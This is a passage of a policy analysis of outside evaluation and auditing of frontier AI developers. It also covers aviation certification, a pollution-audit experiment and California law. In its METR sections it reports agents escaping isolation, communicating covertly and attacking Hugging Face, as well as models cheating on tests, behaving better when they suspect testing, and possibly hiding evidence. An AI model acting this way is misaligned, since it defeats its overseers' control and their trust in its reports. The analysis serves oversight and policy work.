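An evaluator with access only to the finished model can ask it questions and set it tasks, as a customer would. This testing can find many dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, but it reveals little about why the model behaves as it does. If the safeguards block a request, the evaluator also can't tell what the model would have done without them. Government testers therefore ask for versions with the safeguards off and the raw reasoning visible.

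Some risks also depend on how the company uses its models, which customers cannot observe. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how their staff used the models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents would run by themselves without people knowing. To judge that risk, an evaluator needs to know what permissions the agents have and who is watching them, as well as what the model can do.

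An evaluator who has the model's weights can train the model further, to see what someone who stole it might get out of it, or examine the network's internal activity as it runs. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find out whether the model behaved better when it recognised a test. METR's terms exclude details of architecture, which could make such research harder for its team.

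Even with access to a model's weights, outside evaluators may not be able to tell why it does very well on alignment tests. It may have learned to act as its makers intend, or its training may have rewarded it for passing similar tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell from outside whether training just taught a model to game the benchmarks. Evaluators present during training could see which tasks the company used and what it changed after a bad result, which would give them a much better chance of finding out. They could also ask for changes while these were still easy to make.

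Access is only part of what makes an assessment trustworthy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four levels of assurance for how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. METR's presence at Anthropic is continuous, unlike most audits. But a company determined to deceive METR's six people could keep a project off the systems they can search, or tell staff not to mention it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, and a plan involving many employees might well leak. Still, METR's arrangement relies on more goodwill than the top level of assurance should need.

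### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The fullest outside investigation of an AI incident so far followed an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the attack and published their reports on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's own.

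A post of 28 July, listed in METR's *Updates*, had already set out the questions that an outside investigation of this kind should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. METR called its August work a "brief" investigation and limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so it did not cover whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped the test sooner.

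OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they escaped their enclosures and found an unauthorised way to communicate. According to METR's report, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed.

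METR also investigated the motive. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test, which was the obvious explanation. A company that assumed theft might have stored the answers somewhere else, but that would do little to stop agents from investigating and attacking the scoring system itself.

METR could count the agents that joined in, but it had to infer their motives from what they wrote and did. Those inferences are less certain than the count because models don't always write down everything that influences them, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra can largely control what they write. METR was therefore right to use the word "seemed" when describing the agents' motives.

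Investigators who arrive after an incident also depend on whatever records the company kept. METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as their other critical security systems. If agents had altered the logs in July, an investigator might not have known. An embedded evaluator could check before the next incident whether the records are complete and whether an agent could tamper with them.

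Outsiders have also begun testing the systems that AI companies use to monitor agents. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses the company had missed. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and also found weaknesses the company had missed. These tests don't depend on a model misbehaving, because the visitors play the misbehaving agent themselves.

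### Why test results can mislead

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete about half the time. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and published a summary on 26 June, the day OpenAI's restricted preview began. Its estimate of the model's time horizon was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the tasks on which the model had cheated.

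That is the difference between a long working day and nearly seven working weeks. Cheating here means getting credit for a task without doing the work the testers wanted to measure. Counting a cheated task as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved it honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it never showed. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit that two of the three figures far exceed.

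Officials would have serious trouble using a time horizon as the threshold for release. With a limit of, say, 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed or failed depending on a scoring rule about which experts could reasonably disagree. The cheating itself may be more useful to know about than any of the three numbers, because a model that cheats on tests may also take shortcuts in real work for customers. According to Business Standard, METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on hard tests by getting at hidden information.

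Models can also distort results by behaving well when they suspect they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic, UK AISI and Apollo Research all found this tendency in Sonnet 4.5, which was released in 2025. In one set of tests, the model's outputs showed that it suspected a test about 13% of the time, but it could have suspected one more often without showing it.

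Anthropic's researchers therefore examined the model's internal activity and identified patterns that seemed to represent ideas such as fake or suspicious content. They found that these patterns had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed the patterns during the tests, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even so, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. The researchers concluded that recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

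Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception is reassuring, but it also raises a concern about testing. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not rule out that the rate was low partly because the model was aware of being tested. The problem persisted in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra often suspected that UK AISI's simulations were not real. Testers can make tests more realistic, but models also get better at spotting the remaining errors.

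Embedded evaluators can partly avoid the problem of models recognizing tests by studying what a model does in ordinary work at the company. When a model is fixing a real bug for a real engineer, there are fewer signs that it is being tested. But ordinary work may rarely put a model in a position where it might do something terrible. Months of good conduct therefore wouldn't show what it would do in an unusual situation, so evaluators need evidence from tests as well as from ordinary work.

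### METR's public disagreements with Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports for a year before its team began working inside the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people tend to be poor judges of how much AI helps them. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of the work.

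In November METR went further and publicly disputed one of Anthropic's judgements. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR had read the private version of the company's risk report, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

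The dispute also came late. METR published on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it referred to, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. A review like this can correct the company's thinking about its next model, but it would need to be much faster to work as a check before release.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of its progress, and interviews with its researchers. METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself, though development might well accelerate further.

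METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so readers can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

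Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a better reason than most companies give for secrecy, but it is also convenient, because a company worried only about its competitors would have redacted the same things. He also said that the study had begun well before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from their work.

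Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but also more material that the company won't let them publish. METR (2026) took a sensible approach to this in a March review, judging Anthropic's redactions by how much they covered, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the missing material affected the conclusions. This gives a reader who trusts METR a fair idea of how much is missing. In its spring pilot, METR reported that, apart from a few exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

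Cotra's essay explains that trust may not be enough because researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants have agreed rules to judge a company against, but AI evaluators are still working out what the rules should be. If the evidence stays inside the company, other researchers can't find mistakes in METR's reasoning or use its work to build better methods. Cotra thinks evaluators can usefully verify companies' claims, but that people have begun to talk about verifying and auditing before there are many standards to audit against.

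### Depending on the company for access

METR's *Featured Research* reports that METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Under Anthropic's conditions, evaluators must hold no shares in the company they assess and must not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial conditions, but its six employees work on Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement.

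An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its findings, even if no one asks it to. It might choose a milder word or accept a doubtful redaction. Career interests add to the problem, because AI companies employ many of the few people with the skills for this work. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. This shortage also makes METR hard to replace if it becomes too friendly with the companies.

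The record so far is better than these incentives suggest. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. METR published its two November reports while Anthropic was preparing to go public, when an awkward finding could have been expensive. METR's finding about the pace of research may have contributed to Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next pre-training run, although neither organisation has publicly linked the two. None of these findings required Anthropic to give up a finished product, which would be a harder test of the relationship.

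In September, Amodei called on governments to require other frontier developers to host embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes them among five principles for a federal law. A legal requirement would make the banking comparison more accurate, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The law would also have to specify who chooses the evaluators. If companies could still choose, they could comply by hiring the least demanding team available. A public body could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry, an idea with some support from experiments on pollution auditors.

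More evaluators would also mean more people with access to valuable secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An intruder who got into an embedded team's accounts at four or five companies could learn a lot about all of them, so any law would need to set security standards for the evaluators too.

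SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish, even though Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include the freedom to publish. Anthropic could fix this weakness without waiting for Congress. Details that would help someone make a biological weapon should stay secret, but Anthropic could protect them with the same narrow redactions it uses for METR. SecureBio could then at least tell the public whether it had found a serious problem.

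## Evidence from aviation certification and pollution audits

Outside checks on frontier models are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent harm. Aviation and pollution control have longer records, which offer evidence on how far a regulator can rely on a company to check itself or hire its own auditor. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, official inquiries examined how the American regulator had relied on Boeing's staff. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists ran a randomised experiment on who chooses and pays pollution auditors.

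### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, so the FAA can block its release. But the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees decide, on the agency's behalf, whether parts of a design meet FAA rules. Boeing calls these employees authorised representatives. It already paid them, and from 2009 it also chose them and had them report to its managers.

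In 2016, at the busiest stage of the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. It is scathing about Boeing but draws heavily on the company's own emails and test records.

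### How MCAS got through

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically when it detected those conditions. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

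The committee found that Boeing knew early on how dangerous an unexpected MCAS activation could be. In November 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to one and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

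In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training, and Southwest had 200 of the planes on firm order by early 2017.

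In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more power at low speeds. Within hours, FAA officials who didn't know about the redesign agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. That June an authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues discounted these concerns, and the representative didn't pass them on to the FAA.

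The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the day before, but a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to switch off power to the controls MCAS was moving. The captain's maintenance entry left this out, so the next crew didn't know about it.

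After this crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

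### What the FAA failed to follow up

Boeing's silence was only part of the problem. The FAA had asked experts from NASA and from American and foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. They published their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

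But the panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the plane and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. The agency was too little involved to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying the software, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

The House Committee added that the FAA offices responsible for different parts of the certification communicated poorly, and that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. One such case concerned lightning protection on a different plane, the 787. Taking work back from Boeing's employees would not have stopped managers from overruling experts, because those managers worked for the government.

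Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with regulations. The House transportation committee responded that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was flawed. Similarly, an AI system could pass an audit that tests only compliance and still be unsafe if the rules are flawed.

### The case for delegation, and the 2020 law

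The FAA and its predecessors had delegated certification work for decades while flying became very safe. In the ten years before the Ethiopian crash, only one passenger died in an accident on a large American airline. A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue. Manufacturers also know their designs best. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

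The safety record is good evidence that delegation can coexist with safe flying, but weaker evidence that delegation made flying safe. Engines, pilot training and air traffic control also improved, and investigators had spent decades learning from earlier crashes.

In December 2020, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve each new authorised representative, and a manager who interferes with one can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. For the most critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating its findings.

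Each of these changes addresses something that went wrong with MCAS. If they had applied in 2012, Boeing would have had to describe the system fully, and the FAA would have had to examine whether pilots could respond in time. The law also set up an expert panel to review how manufacturers use their delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganised system gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against representatives, but that they could still do so through pay and furlough decisions.

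### From aircraft to AI models

No AI regulator formally deputises a developer's staff, but governments already depend on developers for much of what they know about a model. The FAA's experience suggests that governments need a legal right to see unfavourable test results, and that company staff who pass on such results need protection. It also supports giving CAISI enough money to hire competent testers.

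A regulator also has to know when the product changes. The FAA officials who approved the pilots' manual had outdated information about MCAS, and UK AISI's first results for Claude Mythos Preview soon went out of date. Developers should therefore have to report significant changes made to a model after its review, even if its name stays the same.

Aviation has a large advantage over AI because its regulators have numerical safety standards. They expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They also have a figure for how quickly a pilot should react, so the test pilot's ten-second reaction should have alarmed anyone who saw it. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how often a model like GPT-6 Astra must refuse forbidden cyber work.

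Aircraft are also easier to test because they can't detect a test and behave better during it, as an AI model might. Development cycles differ too. Boeing took more than five years to develop and certify the MAX, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A process as thorough as aircraft certification would probably not finish until long after the developer had replaced the model.

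### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, who measure pollution at each plant three times a year. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. By the time the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants, most of them textile factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half the plants to new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

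| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central pool, $900 on average |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, who repeated a random 20% of them |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, $700 to $1,050 per audit, depending on accuracy |

The old price of an audit was often less than the roughly $800 it cost to audit a typical textile plant properly, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

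Engineers also made unannounced visits to some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones. For particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The engineers' readings did not bunch there, which rules out the innocent explanation that plants were keeping their pollution slightly under the limit.

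Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. Because the same firms behaved differently under different incentives, the improvement didn't come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment.

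Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules had a large effect on the average, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated reduction nearly in half. The researchers give good reasons to think those extreme readings were genuine.

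The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many stayed above the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It did so in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

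### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers had too few plants to test each new rule separately, so they introduced the rules as a package. The experiment therefore can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements each contributed.

The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when the bonus began, while reports from the other plants stayed roughly flat. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else could have changed that year. Tentative evidence suggests that repeat measurements also helped. Auditors whose work had recently been checked by engineers became more accurate at plants under the old rules too, apparently because they realised they might be checked there as well.

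Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, they could look for lenient ones even if a central pool paid, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business even if engineers repeated some measurements. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid less than the work cost would still have a reason to invent the results. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

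Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator but doesn't pay it, which resembles one of these untested halfway arrangements. The Gujarat results can't show whether removing payment alone is enough. METR's public criticism of Anthropic is better evidence on that point, although it comes from a single evaluator.

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, cites a two-year randomised trial of environmental auditors and concludes that companies should ideally neither select nor directly pay their auditors. It also warns that auditors who hope to sell a client other services tend to produce more favourable audits. It criticises an AI audit in which the audited company, Pymetrics, helped decide what questions the auditors would ask.

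*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes giving early access to a group of auditors not selected by the developer. Under the White House Accord, each company picks its own auditors.

A public body could appoint private auditors instead. According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), this would reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of skills, but also add bureaucracy and delay. Private auditors might get less access than a government agency would, and some would need security clearances. The delay would matter less if the public body appointed each company's team in advance, rather than starting a search when a model was nearly ready.

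Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and could do much the same work. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that the field has few technical experts and that many of them hold shares in frontier AI companies. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before auditors join companies they have audited, and limits on selling other services to those companies. Because experts are scarce, it would allow exceptions if auditors justified and disclosed them.

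Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works. That would suit AI companies, whose internal systems take months to understand, although *Outsider Oversight* notes that long relationships can also threaten an auditor's independence. Gujarat already limited firms to three years of auditing the same plant. It also certified auditors and could decertify them for false reports. Auditors still invented readings, so a state that plans a register of AI auditors should not expect registration alone to keep them honest.

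Repeat checks are the hardest part of the reform to copy for AI. In Gujarat, the engineers measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods, typically about ten days after the auditor. Two competent, honest teams testing an AI model can reach very different answers if, for example, they score the model's cheating differently, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A bonus for matching another team's answer might encourage auditors to choose the scoring rule they expected the other team to use.

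Repeat checks could work well for simpler facts. A second auditor could verify whether monitoring ran throughout a test, whether the logs are complete, or how many requests from a fixed set a filter blocks. These facts wouldn't settle whether a model is safe to release, but repeating the audit could catch false results from a dishonest or careless auditor.

AI audits may also have less room for improvement than Gujarat's did. Many Gujarat auditors apparently skipped measurements altogether, and nothing suggests that leading AI evaluators do the same. The 80% figure is therefore a poor prediction of what the same reform would achieve in AI.

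The reform also did little to get more plants to submit reports. Each year, about 30% of the plants under the new rules submitted none, and the difference from the other plants was not statistically significant. The regulator could at least punish these plants, because the law required an audit. It could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which is probably why more honest reports led the worst polluters to clean up. The White House Accord does not back its auditors with a legal requirement or penalties like these.

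## State laws in California, Illinois and New York

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers that, unlike the White House Accord, lets the state attorney general sue a company that breaks it. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires them to hire an outside auditor every year. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the laws very similar apart from the audit. None of them lets an official hold back a model because it is dangerous.

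### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as "large" and has more duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

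A developer's revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales would be exempt from most of SB 53, however capable its model was. It would still have to publish basic facts about each release and report serious incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so because its civil penalties apply only to large developers.

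A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

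The framework must cover subjects such as capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and the review of risks before a release or extensive internal use. The company decides what to promise on each. For example, it must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside evaluation. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not stop a developer from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February.

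A large developer must follow its own framework until it changes it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This is an improvement on a voluntary policy, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework's promises vague.

The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. Giving a model to selected partners to use counts as a release, unless the main purpose is testing. A staged launch like that of GPT-5.6 should therefore trigger the reporting duty at the first stage.

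California's law also partly covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

SB 53 also forbids developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. SB 53 would protect an AI employee who spoke up in a position like that of Boeing's authorised representatives, but it wouldn't require anyone to speak up.

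### Which incidents the state hears about

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
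- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

This list may not cover the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the case for reporting it would rest on deception. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's agents evaded its controls without deceiving the company, or that the attack didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI published an account of the attack anyway, but a company that didn't want to disclose one could use the same arguments.

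California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders would struggle to find out what a company had reported. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information every year, starting in 2027.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough."

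The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that it makes sense to collect information before imposing technical requirements or approvals, because nobody yet agrees on how to define dangerous behaviour in AI. This is a fair argument for starting with disclosure, but a weaker one against checking what companies disclose, since lawmakers need accurate reports to learn from them.

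### The choices California still has to make

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by lead writer Scott Singer and others, examines how California should carry out SB 53. The report supports letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. It notes that in the year after SB 53 passed, some hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

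California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort through incident information. The statute allows for these decisions. For example, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The Carnegie report also urges California to improve its ability to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

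Some contributors to the report have since joined organizations with a stake in the questions it addresses. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. They finished their work on the report before moving, and nothing suggests that their new employers influenced it.

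### Private verifiers with public approval

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and would have sent the results to the attorney general. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate the auditors instead.

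California's SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization", for firms with proven expertise. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status and develop procedures for revoking it. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain the tests and methods they would use. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a verifier to charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

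An approved verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes to its governance or funding. It does not have to report what it found at the companies it assessed.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to join a public register before they sell or conduct an audit of the controls that state law requires for an AI system (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must disclose their certifications, the California laws they audit under, and their standard procedure, though they may redact trade secrets. They can't audit their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

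These rules would prevent some of the abuses that Desai warned about, such as a firm designing a company's controls and then auditing them. But legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars an individual auditor from seeking or negotiating a job with the client only during the audit.

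The auditor must give the client a report listing any deficiencies and any gaps in the access the auditor received, but the client doesn't have to publish it. Joining the register doesn't prove competence, and the state must display a notice that it doesn't endorse anyone listed.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and a developer that does so gains little legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that this protection weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. At first, a certified developer would have had a defence against liability if someone sued over an injury or property damage. A later draft offered a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. A good audit might help persuade a jury that the company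 was careful, but an audit that found a fault the company then ignored could seriously damage its defence.

### Will companies choose the easiest verifier?

Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, argues that outside experts can adapt quickly as the technology changes. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, said the state would set the outcomes it wants and qualified private experts would check whether AI systems achieve them. Competing verifiers could try new tests without waiting for officials to rewrite a regulation, and a firm with better methods could win more clients. This flexibility would be valuable because METR and UK AISI have both had to replace or reinterpret tests within months.

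Developers may prefer the most lenient verifier to the one with the best methods. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, which stops a company from paying directly for a pass but not from switching to a more lenient verifier, as plants in Gujarat could also do. The agency can punish bad verifiers only if it notices them, and the verifiers' annual reports contain no findings that would show which firm never fails anyone.

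If a certificate had given developers a defence in court, they would have had a strong incentive to look for a lenient verifier. The weak legal protection reduces that incentive, but it also reduces the incentive to undergo a rigorous audit, and many developers may not seek certification at all. California could have offered more protection in return for a more demanding audit by a verifier the state selected.

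The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations objected that the market for AI audits was "virtually non-existent" and wanted professional standards for auditors. The chamber also doubted that a proposed seven-member state commission could write standards for every use of AI. The final version of SB 813 has no commission and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Private verifiers may well adapt quickly, but they have to wait until 2028 for the state's criteria, while OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than five months.

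### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

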